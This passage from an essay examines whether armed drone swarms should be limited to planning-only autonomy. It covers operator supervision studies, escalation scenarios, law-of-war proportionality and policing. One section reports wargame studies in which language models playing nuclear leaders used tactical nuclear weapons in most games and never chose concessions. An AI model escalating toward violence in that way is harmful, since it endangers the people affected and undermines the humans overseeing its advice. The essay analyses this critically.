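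Both commanders had also helped to develop the system and had worked on the project for four years. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so a model was used to estimate the visual part of their workload. The "enemies" and "civilians" in the town were printed codes, which the robots' software looked up in a table. Having to decide whether a ship was a minelayer or a trawler would have added to a commander's workload.

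The study shows that one trained person can keep about a hundred robots busy, usually without being overwhelmed. It did not test whether that person would notice a robot doing something wrong.

### What pilots know about fifteen drones

A more recent experiment did test what operators knew. In *FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026), six experienced drone pilots used a headset showing the city as a miniature model to supervise 5, 10 and 15 simulated drones inspecting buildings. Three times in each seven-minute session, the researchers froze the simulation, hid the display and asked questions such as how many drones had stopped and why.

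Xu and colleagues had calculated from earlier tests that each drone would need about 25 seconds of attention roughly every 263 seconds, which gives a fan-out of 10.6. The 70 per cent rule would lower that to about seven.

| | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of the drones' status (out of 1) | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Workload (out of 10) | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Points inspected per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |
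| Points inspected by the whole fleet | 198 | 382 | about 480 |

The pilots' awareness dropped between 5 and 10 drones. The difference between 10 and 15 was much smaller, and means little with only six pilots. But the fleet inspected more points as drones were added, so an employer who looked only at output would choose 15, even though the pilots knew less about what the drones were doing.

Pilots often stepped in to improve the inspection when they supervised five drones, but with 15, the largest fleet, they mostly left the drones alone and responded to alarms. One pilot said, "15 I only do in a simulator." Xu and colleagues treat 5 to 10 drones as the practical range, and expect the limit to be lower in real flights because of delays and poor video.

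The drones in this experiment chose for themselves which wall to inspect next, partly based on how many other drones were already there. Several pilots asked for more planning before take-off, and one said he would know where to look if he knew where each drone would go first. This slightly favours the planning-only limit, because a supervisor can easily spot a drone leaving an approved route but can't assume something is wrong when a drone that chooses its own route goes somewhere unexpected. The experiment didn't test the same task with fixed routes, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

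In combat, each person still supervises far fewer drones than this. *Drone-Megaddon 2026* (Krishnan and Ting, 2026) reports that small units in sustained operations typically assign one operator to each drone, because flying and watching several at once is so demanding. In Ukraine, even a three-drone group that uses Swarmer's software has a crew of three.

### Twenty approvals in a minute

Under reading (b), the operator must approve every change to the plan. If each drone needs one change every ten minutes, the eight drones on the coast produce a request about every 75 seconds, which is manageable. Two hundred drones would produce 20 requests a minute, which would leave the operator three seconds for each.

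If twenty route changes need approval within one minute, the supervisor has an average of three seconds for each. That is enough time to press a button, but not to check a new route against a map. If a proper check takes 15 seconds, the supervisor will need five minutes to get through all twenty, and a drone flying at 15 metres per second will cover 4.5 kilometres in that time. The requests are also likely to arrive together, because one gust of wind or one jammer can disrupt many routes at once.

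The software could combine the 20 changes into one proposal and give the operator the whole minute to consider it. This makes sense when the changes serve one purpose, such as closing a gap in a search. But the operator would be judging a summary and depending on the software to flag a bad route among the 20.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a computer's advice too readily or to overlook problems it hasn't flagged. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured it in 1999 with students doing a simulated flying task. Some students had a computer that alerted them to events and was usually right. They missed about 41 per cent of the events it failed to flag, while students without the computer missed about 3 per cent of the same events. Those with the computer also tended to follow its wrong advice, even when reliable instruments contradicted it.

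Trained officers may do better than students. The commanders in the Swarm Forge trials rejected the white pickups, but those were outside the area of operations, which is easy to see on a map. A wrong target inside the area would be harder to catch, especially if it were one of 20 proposals in a minute.

Distrusting the automation can also cause problems. The OFFSET commander who stopped relying on the dispatcher became overloaded by choosing vehicles individually. An operator who checks everything can supervise only a few drones. Checking very little makes it possible to supervise a hundred, but that supervision may not add much safety.

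### Whether there should be a maximum

Some people conclude from this evidence that nobody should use a group of drones too large for a person to supervise. An operator who cannot follow what the drones are doing cannot refuse a bad plan or stop a bad attack, so their approval is a formality. The pilots' awareness fell between 5 and 10 drones, which supports this view.

However, this limit is hard to set as a number. Estimates in these studies range from fewer than two robots to about a hundred, depending on the task and on what counts as supervision. A limit of ten would rule out a hundred camera drones on separate, approved routes but allow ten armed drones. The armed drones could do far more harm if nobody watched them for several minutes, while the camera drones could do little.

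The opposite conclusion is that supervising the group as a whole is enough if the autonomy and the display are good. Adams argues this for civilian work. According to Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds*, she expects delivery drones to make business sense at scale only if one person is responsible for many of them. This seems right for deliveries and inspections, since a drone in trouble can usually land or go home. But the display is least reliable when the operator needs it most. The commanders in OFFSET lost their view of the group when the network failed, and an enemy with a jammer would try to cause the same failure.

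The fan-out formula suggests that neglect time is a better basis for a rule than the size of the group. A drone on an approved search route has a long neglect time, so one person can supervise many. A drone that is about to fire has a neglect time of zero, because it needs constant attention. Dividing zero by any interaction time and adding 1 gives a fan-out of 1. Whatever the law requires of human control, an operator can give proper attention to only one firing decision at a time, so a group that needs several at once must have more operators or be ordered to wait.

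## Escalation, mass attack and spread

Ordering a group of drones to wait is harder when another country's drones are closing in on it. Two groups that react to each other could turn a small incident into a fight before either operator knows what caused it.

### How a patrol incident could become a battle

Suppose two navies, Blue and Red, patrol opposite sides of a disputed reef, each with a group of twenty armed drones that coordinate themselves. Both navies have given their drones the same two rules. If the other side's drones approach, the group sends one and a half times as many to meet them. If the group loses a drone, the rest open fire.

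A false position signal leads four Blue drones across the line, and Red's group follows its rules and sends six to meet them. Under the same kind of rules, Blue's group raises its number to nine, Red's goes to fourteen, and Blue's sends all twenty. At 15 seconds per response, this takes a minute. The sky over the reef is now crowded, and a Blue drone collides with a Red one. Each group has lost a drone, so both follow their rules and open fire, though nobody ordered an attack.

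Let $a$ be the number of drones Red sends for each approaching Blue drone, and $b$ the number Blue sends for each approaching Red one. Once each side has responded, the number of drones has changed by a factor of $ab$. Here $a$ and $b$ are both 1.5, so the factor is 2.25 and the incident grows. If Blue sent only one drone for every two that approached, the factor would be 0.75 and the incident would die down, even if Red changed nothing. Real encounters are less smooth, since one shot can matter more than ten approaching drones, but the arithmetic suggests that restraint by one side can sometimes be enough to stop an incident from growing.

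*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a similar hypothetical cascade between countries. Leaders program red lines into their drone fleets to look tough, and each automatic response crosses another of the enemy's red lines. Leaders who want to stop the escalation then look weak at home. The scenario is not evidence that such a war is likely.

The planning-only limit would help at the reef if people had to approve new plans, as in readings (a) and (b). Blue's other sixteen drones would stay on their routes until someone decided to move them. Reading (c) would help much less, because a computer on Blue's ship could send all twenty drones as fast as they could send themselves. No reading would stop a single armed drone from firing on its own when another drone approached.

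### The comparison with a stock-market crash

Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a former Pentagon official, calls this kind of runaway conflict a "flash war". The name comes from the "flash crash" of May 2010, when trading programs reacted to one another faster than people could intervene. The Dow Jones index lost nearly 9 per cent within minutes and recovered in less than an hour (Keating, 2026, *How AI could make wars go nuclear*).

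The comparison fits because rivals write their programs separately and keep them secret. If engineers struggle to test how ten of their own navy's drones will behave together, they have even less chance of testing them against an enemy's unknown software. Each program can also seem sensible by itself, like the rules at the reef.

The comparison with the stock market crash is weaker when it comes to stopping escalation. Regulators can halt all trading when prices move too fast, but CNAS (2018) points out that battlefields have no such fail-safe. Stock exchanges also cancelled many of the strangest trades after the crash, but a ship's sinking can't be undone. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law sees the market's circuit breakers as a promising model for military AI. A navy could build a circuit breaker into its own drones, though it would be reluctant to let them pause while enemy drones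 were still shooting.

Drones are also much slower than trading programs. At 20 metres per second, a drone takes more than eight minutes to fly ten kilometres. If the two patrols stayed that far apart, their operators would have time to talk to each other, whatever software the drones ran. Missiles would greatly shorten that time.

Defense One (2015) describes a person in the decision process as a "human circuit breaker". It gives the example of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of incoming missiles to be false and did not alert his superiors. The planning-only limit would put someone in a similar position before drones changed their plan, but that person would need enough time to question the information on the screen.

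### Wargames with autonomous forces

RAND's 2020 report *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* drew on a wargame in which the speed of AI and autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. To show resolve, players also changed how much autonomy their systems had, which suggests that people may loosen control during a crisis, when mistakes do the most harm. RAND called the work exploratory. One game can show that such escalation is plausible, but not how often it would happen.

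Burgess Laird, who contributed to that study, describes further dangers in RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020). A country that fears a very fast attack could strike first. Weapons programmed to exploit every opportunity might also attack during a pause that the enemy meant as an opening for talks. Requiring human approval of new plans should reduce this second danger, since a person can at least consider why the enemy has stopped.

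Laird also imagines NATO swarms attacking Russian air defences and command posts in Kaliningrad. Russia's nuclear forces rely on some of the same networks, so Moscow might believe its nuclear weapons were under attack and use them before it lost them. Limiting AI to planning would not help here, because a preplanned attack on the same targets would look just as threatening.

Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* describes a later game that tested safety rules. Experts played through a future crisis in the South China Sea, in which an American carrier group supported the Philippines, and the United States and China both had large fleets of uncrewed aircraft, ships and submarines. The experts concluded that the United States should adopt the rules even if China refused or broke them, which is consistent with the arithmetic in the reef example. CNAS's *Autonomy and International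 Stability* (2024) proposes measures including areas closed to armed uncrewed vehicles and a way to signal that a country has lost control of one. If the four stray Blue drones had sent such a signal, Red might have held back.

In autumn 2025, Keating played one of China's top generals in a Hoover Institution war game about Taiwan. His team could switch on an AI hub that coordinated the defences of every Chinese ship in the region and had reached 95 per cent accuracy in tests. They switched it on but required their own final order before it could fire. A few days later in the game, it malfunctioned and fired on an American vessel without that order, killing several people and bringing China and the United States close to war.

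The malfunction was scripted, so the game provides no evidence of how often such systems fail. It does provide some evidence about people, since every group kept the requirement for a final human order, however dangerous the crisis became. A ban on autonomous coordination would not have prevented this crisis, because the hub was a central computer rather than a group of vehicles coordinating among themselves.

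The type of drone also affects how quickly a crisis could escalate. The Atlantic Council ran a two-day game called Aquatic Tiger about long-range underwater drones near Taiwan. It points out that these drones move slowly and communicate too little to be constantly retasked. Rapid escalation is therefore more likely among aerial drones.

### Games between language models

Some of the most alarming results on escalation come from war games that did not involve drones. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Both sides chose their moves at the same time, from a list that ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Claude Sonnet 4 used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini 3 Flash in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.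 GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one.

These are percentages of whole games, which averaged about 16 turns. A model with an independent 5 per cent chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would use them at least once in 56 per cent of 16-turn games.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, instead counted single answers from eight models to 151 written scenarios. About half the scenarios concerned escalation, and details such as the country the model advised were varied. On the escalation questions, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 per cent of answers. When a model received the same prompt five times, all five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of these prompts.

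The design of the game may cause some of the escalation. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) ran three small tests and found that models avoided war until one side received the explicit goal of settling a border dispute on its own terms. They ran each test only a few times and let the models write their own moves, so they can't tell which difference from Payne's games mattered.

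The results on these models' reasoning about nuclear war are more relevant to headquarters staff who ask a language model for a plan than to drones that bid for tasks by comparing travel times, which do no such reasoning. The planning-only limit would allow staff to use a model this way. An officer could approve an aggressive plan without knowing that the model would have proposed a milder one if asked again. Running the same request several times would be an easy precaution.

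### When nobody is aboard

Drones may also make escalation less likely. In October 2015, Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia took no visible action. A month later, Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels in Syria.

In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) tested whether the presence of a crew changes the response to a shootdown. He divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams and gave each team 30 minutes to plan a response to the loss of an American reconnaissance aircraft. Four teams learned that the enemy had shot down an unarmed drone. The other three learned that it had shot down a similar aircraft and killed its crew of four. None of the teams that lost a drone proposed military strikes, while all three other teams did. Seven teams is a small sample, but a survey experiment with military officers supported the result.

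When no crew is in danger, commanders can also let an enemy come closer or even fire first, and find out what happened before they respond. President Trump gave the lack of casualties ("We had nobody in the drone") as a reason for restraint after Iran shot down a $130 million American drone in 2019.

The same advantage may tempt leaders to take more risks. According to Boston University's *The Remote Revolution*, Lin-Greenberg himself expects drones to make clashes more frequent, though usually less intense. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) worry that autonomous weapons will make it politically easier to start a war, and that small conflicts between major powers could then grow. Whether drones lead to more strikes overall depends on the size of each effect. If drones doubled the number of incidents but cut the share that led to strikes from 20 to 5 per cent, there would be half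 as many strikes. If they increased incidents fivefold with the same cut, there would be more strikes than before.

Lin-Greenberg's teams had lost one remotely piloted drone and had half an hour to think. They showed restraint after considering what response the loss of a machine justified. At the reef, the drones opened fire before anyone could make that judgment. His evidence therefore supports both using uncrewed vehicles and having a person decide what they do after an incident.

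### Are swarms weapons of mass destruction?

Zachary Kallenborn, who studies drones and terrorism, argues in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point that armed, fully autonomous swarms should count as weapons of mass destruction. He means groups of drones that move, choose targets and collaborate by themselves. His argument has three premises:

1. Weapons of mass destruction can do enormous harm and cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians.
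2. A swarm's harm has no fixed ceiling. Whatever number of casualties counts as "mass", an attacker can pass it by adding drones.
3. Large swarms cannot make the distinction either. People can't control thousands of drones at once, so software must choose the targets, and software can't reliably recognise a civilian or a wounded soldier.

For the second premise, Kallenborn cites Intel, which flew 100 drones at once in 2016 and 2,018 in 2018. But Intel's light-show drones at the Winter Olympics were not a swarm, so the example mainly shows how easily people can fly many drones on a fixed plan.

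Small payloads and short range also limit mass attacks by small drones. A thousand drones with half a kilogram of explosive each carry 500 kilograms in total, slightly more than a single 2,000-pound aircraft bomb contains. That wouldn't destroy many buildings, but a thousand small charges aimed at people in the open could kill far more than one large bomb. The short range means attackers must launch the drones near the target, as Ukraine did in Operation Spiderweb by hiding them in lorries.

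Kallenborn concedes that the harm depends on defences and that countries might hang nets everywhere, but he says swarms could adapt, for example by carrying chemical weapons. This doesn't help his case much, because a chemical weapon already counts as a weapon of mass destruction however it is delivered.

The third premise is the weakest as a claim about all swarms, because Kallenborn himself accepts that warships are easier to tell from civilian vessels than soldiers are from civilians. The premise also concerns how software chooses targets rather than how drones coordinate, so the planning-only limit would not forbid two thousand drones that each picked a target without communicating.

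Large numbers of drones can overwhelm a defence without any coordination. If a defence can shoot down one drone every five seconds and the drones are within its reach for 100 seconds, it stops twenty. That total is the same for an attack of thirty drones or three hundred, whether or not they communicate.

Coordination still makes an attack more efficient. Suppose 100 drones attack 50 radars, the defences have a one-in-two chance of shooting down each drone, and every drone that gets through hits its target. A fixed plan that sends two drones to each radar hits about 37 radars. If the surviving drones could divide the radars among themselves again, they would hit about 48. A fixed plan with 200 drones would hit about 47, so coordination helps about as much here as doubling the fleet. *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems* (2026) reports that numbers and coordination both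 helped in a contest between American military academies with up to 25 drones a side.

The planning-only limit would therefore make some mass attacks more expensive, but an attacker with enough cheap drones could compensate. Restricting software that selects targets would address more of Kallenborn's concern about civilians.

### How coordination spreads

A country has to build or buy each additional aircraft, but once it has working coordination software, it can copy the program to every compatible drone at almost no cost. In a later article for the Modern War Institute, Kallenborn counts at least eleven countries that have announced swarm programmes. He also reports that Israel used a swarm to search for targets in Gaza in May 2021.

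Simple swarms don't require a large defence industry. Around a decade ago, the Naval Postgraduate School built a swarm of fifty drones from commercial parts, linked by Wi-Fi. In February 2024, the Russian company Geoscan released a starter kit of ten quadcopters for practising collective navigation and search.

Kallenborn expects advanced swarms to spread much more slowly. The uncrewed aircraft that the US Air Force wants to fly beside its fighters cost an estimated $20.5 million to $27.5 million each, and anyone who copied their software would still need the aircraft. Even with small drones, a buyer would have to adapt the software to its own motors and radios and test it against jamming.

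Armed groups have so far shown more ability to launch drones than to make them coordinate. In January 2018, Syrian rebels sent ten crude drones together against a Russian base. Russia said it had defeated them, while a group called the Free Alawite Movement claimed to have destroyed a $400 million missile launcher. Kallenborn thinks both sides had reason to lie. There is little evidence of the damage, and no clear evidence that the drones communicated with one another. Islamic State's drones over Mosul in 2016 and 2017 dropped grenades, but people flew them by remote control.

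These groups may not have needed coordination, because a list of waypoints is enough to send ten drones to a fixed base. Coordination would be more useful to a group that was short of pilots or wanted to attack moving vehicles under jamming.

A planning-only limit on armed forces would not bind such groups. It might slow the spread of combat software if armies stopped paying companies to develop it, since there would be less to sell, leak or steal. But rescue teams want drones that divide a search area among themselves, and attackers could use much of the same code. Kallenborn recommends export controls for advanced systems, such as underwater swarms that could hunt nuclear submarines, but assumes that basic swarms will spread anyway.

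## Legal and moral grounds for the limit in war and in policing

Armies and police forces have to use coordination software lawfully, though armed groups that copy it may not care about the law. No treaty appears to contain the planning-only limit, so a legal case for it has to start from older rules about attacks. Distinction requires attackers to aim only at fighters and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. The rule on precautions requires attackers to do everything feasible to check the target, keep civilian harm low, and call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

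*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), applies these rules to autonomous weapons. It covers weapons that choose and attack targets autonomously, but not those that are autonomous only in other functions, such as navigation. Its arguments therefore do not automatically extend to coordination, and some support a ban on drones choosing targets without giving a reason to stop drones from dividing tasks among themselves.

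### Distinction and predictability

The argument from distinction starts from the duty to attack only lawful targets. Whether a target is lawful depends on context, which can change in seconds. Software compares sensor readings with a general profile and cannot reliably judge context, so a person has to decide what the drones attack. In an example from the ICRC, the movements of a soldier laying down a weapon to surrender and of another about to shoulder one could produce similar sensor readings.

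This is a good reason to keep drones from choosing human targets, but it has little to do with coordination. If a commander has approved strikes on three tanks, three drones can divide the tanks among themselves without deciding whether any of them is a lawful target. Coordination could matter if it delayed a strike. A civilian lorry that carries soldiers to the front is a military target only while the army uses it that way, so a drone that takes over the strike half an hour later may hit a lorry that has returned to civilian use. But a slow drone on a fixed plan could make the same mistake, and an expiry time on each approval would reduce the risk in both cases.

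An argument from predictability applies more directly. The law forbids weapons that a user cannot direct at a specific military objective or whose effects the user cannot limit. Complex swarms can show emergent behaviour, which a commander could predict only as a set of probabilities. The ICRC concludes that such swarms would probably be unlawful if they relied on machine learning.

This conclusion does not apply to every group that coordinates. A commander has to predict the effects of an attack, not which drone will cause them. Ten drones can divide ten approved tanks among themselves in 3,628,800 ways, but all of them send one drone to each tank. The effects become difficult to predict when the drones can do more than swap targets, for example when they can add targets or send several drones to one.

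Repeated strikes on people raise a separate problem. The law forbids attackers to fight on the basis that nobody will survive, and the ICRC warns that swarms aimed at people could break this rule by striking soldiers who are already wounded. Swarmer's drones attack until the software recognises the target as destroyed, which makes sense for a vehicle. But if the operator chose a squad of infantry, a second drone might kill soldiers the first had wounded. A ban on autonomous target selection might not prevent this, since a person chose the squad. Requiring a person to approve each further strike would give someone the chance to stop it.

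### Proportionality: one approved strike becomes four

Proportionality provides the best legal argument for limiting coordination itself:

1. Before an attack, a commander must weigh the expected civilian harm against the expected military advantage.
2. The result depends on how much force will land in one place.
3. Drones that reassign themselves can change that amount after the commander has weighed it.
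4. Commanders cannot yet rely on software to weigh it again.
5. A person must therefore approve any reassignment that changes the combined force on a place.

Suppose a navy wants to destroy four radar trucks before its ships pass an enemy coast. Three trucks are on empty headlands, and the fourth is beside houses in a fishing port. Each of the navy's four drones has a 70 per cent chance of destroying a truck. The commander expects a strike in the port to kill one civilian, judges that this is not excessive given the danger to the ships, and approves one drone for each truck.

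After launch, the three trucks on the headlands drive into a tunnel. Under a rule in the drones' software, a drone without a target joins the attack on the nearest approved radar, so all four fly to the port and strike together. If their chances of success are independent and each strike kills one civilian on average, the figures change as follows.

| Drones sent to the port | Chance of destroying the radar | Gain from the last drone | Expected civilian deaths |
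|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70 points | 1 |
| 2 | 91% | 21 points | 2 |
| 3 | 97.3% | 6.3 points | 3 |
| 4 | 99.2% | 1.9 points | 4 |

The law does not specify how many deaths destroying a radar can justify, so these figures cannot establish where the harm becomes excessive. But the commander's judgment about one drone does not apply to four. She might well have refused to accept a fourth death for a gain of less than two percentage points. The radar was a military target throughout and a person had approved it, so nobody broke the rule of distinction, and a ban on drones choosing their own targets would not have prevented the extra strikes.

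Sari and Evans (2026) explain in *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict* that software cannot simply repeat the commander's judgment, because proportionality means weighing things that have no common measure, and the answer depends on professional judgment in the particular circumstances. Even for the simpler task of verifying a target, nobody has agreed whether high certainty means a probability of 0.72, 0.81 or 0.98. Sari and Evans think a commander could let software estimate how many civilians an attack would affect, provided the estimate was reliable enough and the commander then did the weighing.

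Existing law makes it hard for the commander to ignore that all four drones could strike. According to the ICRC, anyone who activates an autonomous weapon must ensure that every strike it could make would be lawful. By the same reasoning, a commander who launches drones that can converge on the port must judge the effect of all four strikes. The law judges her by the harm she expected, not the harm that occurred, so an honest and reasonable mistake is not a violation. But she could hardly call the extra strikes unexpected if the rule that caused them was in the drones' software.

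Lawyers disagree about what counts as one attack. The ICRC counts each engagement of a particular person or object as one attack, whether it involves one strike or several at once. Four drones hitting the port radar together would therefore be a single attack with four expected deaths. Several countries, including Britain, France and Germany, want commanders to judge the military advantage of an attack as a whole, which might allow the navy to count all four radars together. That wouldn't help justify the attack that took place, which would destroy about one radar with four expected deaths, when the approved plan would have destroyed 2.8 radars on average with one expected death.

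This argument supports a limit on who approves extra force, which is narrower than the planning-only limit. Two drones could swap headland radars as targets without changing the harm to anyone. Under reading (c), a computer on the ship could send all four drones to the port without approval, causing the same harm as if the drones had negotiated the attack themselves. The commander could let the drones trade targets but authorise only one of them to strike in the port. Each drone could check its own permission, even without a radio link.

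The duty to take precautions gives the limit more mixed support. An operator who doesn't know that three more drones are on their way cannot call them off. The ICRC says attackers can't use an autonomous weapon's speed as an excuse if another feasible weapon would have left time to intervene. This favours plans with pauses for approval. But the duty also covers the choice of weapon, so it would favour drones that coordinate themselves if attackers expected them to harm fewer civilians. The duty is a better argument for requiring a reliable stop command and a display of where every drone is going than for banning such drones.

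### When nobody chose the outcome

Suppose a court investigates the deaths in the port. The programmer wrote a sensible rule for idle drones. The operator approved one strike there. The commander let the group reassign itself because this had worked in tests. None of the three chose to send four drones, and each drone followed its own rule.

Philosophers use the term "responsibility gap" for cases in which nobody can fairly be blamed for a harm. Andreas Matthias applied it to learning machines in 2004. The argument is that people are to blame only for what they could foresee and control, and that drones that coordinate themselves can cause harm nobody could foresee or control. If an army should not use force when nobody can answer for the result, it should not let armed drones coordinate themselves.

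The usual reply is that the commander chose to launch a group that could behave this way. Sari and Evans write that people who delegate tasks to machines keep their legal duties, and the ICRC agrees. If the commander knew about the rule for idle drones and ignored its effects, she was at fault. If nobody could have known what the group would do, the fault was in launching it. Criminal law may still leave a gap, because war crimes generally require intent or knowledge, and several people may each have been careless without any of them committing a crime. The state could owe compensation even then.

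People may also disagree about which standard to apply. IPRI (2025), a Pakistani research institute, warns that accountability may be uneven because some people judge swarms in technical terms and others in operational or humanitarian terms.

The planning-only limit would make investigations easier. If a drone left its approved route, investigators would look for a fault, and if it kept to the route, they would question whoever approved it. When drones divide tasks by auction, a record of every bid would help nearly as much. A learned policy may leave no such record, so the limit would help investigators most when drones use one. But requiring approval can also put the blame on the wrong person. An operator with three seconds to review each request could become what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", someone blamed for a system they barely controlled.

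The objection from human dignity would still apply even if courts could always find someone to blame. Its supporters hold that only a person can understand what it means to end a life, and that whoever decides to kill someone owes them that understanding. On this view, letting a machine decide to kill is wrong even if it makes fewer mistakes than a person would. In a summary of its position paper, the ICRC states that delegating such decisions diminishes the moral agency of the users and the dignity of the people they attack. Critics can reply that a soldier who fires artillery at a map reference never considers the victims as individuals either.

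Even if the objection succeeds, it is mainly about target selection. Once a person has decided to strike an enemy soldier, it makes no difference to the soldier's dignity whether drone 3 or drone 5 carries out the strike. The objection applies to coordination only when the drones' collective choices determine whether someone dies, as with the three additional civilians in the port, whose deaths nobody had considered.

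### Human control or human judgment

Two phrases dominate the debate over how much people should decide. The Red Cross statement *Autonomous weapons* (ICRC, 2026), of 18 November, urged states to preserve "meaningful human control". The American standard is "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that no treaty has settled the matter and that United Nations talks will continue until 2028.

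Supporters of human control disagree about what it should require. ICRC (2022) asked for limits on how long, how widely and on what scale an autonomous weapon operates, so that people could control a specific attack. In a submission to the UN Secretary-General, the ICRC wrote that human control should guide a treaty even if the phrase does not appear in it. Some campaigners want a person to approve every strike. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), writing for a group of academics who campaign for robot arms control, argue against a uniform rule because milder control may be enough for some defensive weapons.

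The best argument for meaningful human control is that it depends on what a person knows and can do during an attack. A navy that proved its drones had passed every test would still not meet the standard if nobody had weighed the effect of four strikes on the port.

*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) compares the two standards. The American approach relies on testing, training and robust design rather than direct human control over every use of force. Many consider it more practical when a threat moves faster than people can respond, when drones cooperate in swarms, or when there are too many drones for anyone to track. The best argument for it is that a commander can exercise judgment beforehand by deciding where, against what and for how long the drones may act. Waiting for approval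 during a missile attack could kill a ship's crew. According to Defense One, General John Murray, then head of the US Army Futures Command, doubted in 2021 that "any human can keep up with a drone swarm" when defending against one.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues find both standards too vague. "Meaningful" control has no measurable criteria when events move fast or involve many machines. "Appropriate" judgment often has no measure of how much is enough, and critics say it can hide responsibility behind contractors' assurances. They want armies to test weapons in unfamiliar conditions, audit failures and keep monitoring weapons in use. In the port example, such a test could reveal how many drones converge when other targets disappear, but it couldn't settle how many deaths a radar is worth. (They also place the Red Cross among supporters of a blanket ban, although its position paper would permit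 some autonomous weapons against military objects.)

*Hands on the Trigger*, an April 2026 report by ARI, an American group that campaigns for AI regulation, focuses on how much time operators have to act. In Iraq in 2003, the operator of a Patriot air-defence system had less than ten seconds before the system shot down a British Tornado jet. The US Army then put launchers on standby, so that firing would require a deliberate human step. In a later incident, an officer ordered launchers to ready status, intending only to prepare, but they automatically fired and hit another friendly aircraft. With drones that coordinate themselves, a commander might similarly allow idle drones to "assist" others without realising that this permits them to fire.

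ARI wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon kills. Commanders could waive the rule if they notified Congress, and it would not apply to defences that must respond without delay. ARI cites research suggesting that people need about three seconds to form even minimal awareness of a situation and gain little after seven. But part of this evidence comes from a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars, who did not have to decide whether a target was lawful.

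ARI defends five seconds as a bare minimum, but it also writes that an operator with ten seconds or less cannot think through a recommendation and override it, which suggests that five is too few. For coordination, the information on the screen may matter more than extra time. The operator at the port could receive four requests to strike the same radar, each identical to the strike the commander had approved. Unless the display added them up, the operator might miss the problem even with a longer wait.

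### Police, borders and guarded sites

A soldier may generally attack an enemy fighter because he is an enemy fighter. A police officer may use force only against a threat that a particular person poses, and only as much as the threat requires. This gives the limit a stronger basis:

1. Officers must justify each use of force by what a person is doing at that moment.
2. Where they can, they must first give a warning and try milder means.
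3. Drones that reassign themselves can increase the force on a person or crowd without anyone making these judgments.
4. An officer must therefore approve every increase.

Suppose a police supervisor approves one canister of tear gas to clear a street. Three other drones, whose assigned streets are already empty, join in, so the crowd receives four times as much gas, and its way out may be blocked. A military commander might try to justify the extra harm by the value of a target. The police supervisor has no such target, and the availability of three more drones doesn't make the crowd more dangerous.

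Courts also examine how the authorities planned an operation. In 1988 British soldiers shot dead three IRA members in Gibraltar, believing that the three were about to set off a bomb. In *McCann and Others v United Kingdom* (1995), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that the soldiers honestly believed this, but found that Britain had violated the right to life through its planning and control of the operation. The authorities had not allowed enough for the possibility that their intelligence was wrong. The judgment supports having a plan that someone can defend in court, but it also shows that a bad plan can cause deaths when everyone follows it.

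Surveillance raises concerns even when nobody uses force, so a ban on autonomous target selection would not address them. One drone above a junction might film a passer-by for a minute, but six drones that take turns tracking her could follow her to a clinic, a political meeting and her home. Drones on fixed routes could not easily do this, because their routes are set before anyone knows where she will go.

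However, police can track people without using drones that coordinate themselves. In 2020 aircraft photographed most of Baltimore for up to twelve hours a day, and analysts could use the images to trace people's movements. A federal appeals court ruled in 2021 that doing this without a warrant violated the US Constitution. The planning-only limit would make it harder to follow someone live, but drones flying a fixed grid could still collect similar images. Rules on warrants and on storing footage would protect privacy better than the limit would.

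If drones coordinate by each moving to the widest gap in a line around a protest, they may close all the exits even though no officer ordered them to contain the crowd. People who see drones following them from street to street may also stay away from the next protest, even if the drones are unarmed. Requiring an officer to approve each change of position would at least make someone decide whether to surround the crowd.

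At borders, the same drones may operate under police rules in peacetime and the law of war once fighting starts. Simmons-Edler and colleagues imagine an autonomous weapon on a border patrol that mistakes warning shots for an attack and returns fire. A single drone could make that mistake, but one in a coordinating group could also summon the others. At a guarded site such as an airbase, a person at the fence might also be hard to judge. They could be a saboteur, a protester or a lost hiker, and crossing the fence does not by itself justify shooting them. Drones could divide the perimeter among themselves to keep watch, provided a human guard decided on any use of force.

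Police and guards can also usually wait for approval more easily than soldiers can, because nobody is likely to be jamming their radios and they can often reach a supervisor.

The case for the limit is much weaker in unarmed search and rescue. The arguments about proportionate force and the dignity of a target do not apply, and people can die while drones wait for approval. Drones could still crash into people or film them at home, but rules on safe flying and on the use of footage would address those risks without making the drones wait.

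### The people a ban would harm

If armies ought to choose the means that harm the fewest people, and drones that coordinate themselves would sometimes harm fewer, then a ban on coordination will also sometimes cause avoidable deaths in war.

Suppose the commander needs a 99 per cent chance of destroying the radar in the port and judges that this would justify four civilian deaths. A fixed plan sends all four drones at once. Drones that coordinate could attack one at a time and stop when the radar was destroyed. On average they would make

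$$1 + 0.3 + 0.09 + 0.027 \approx 1.4$$

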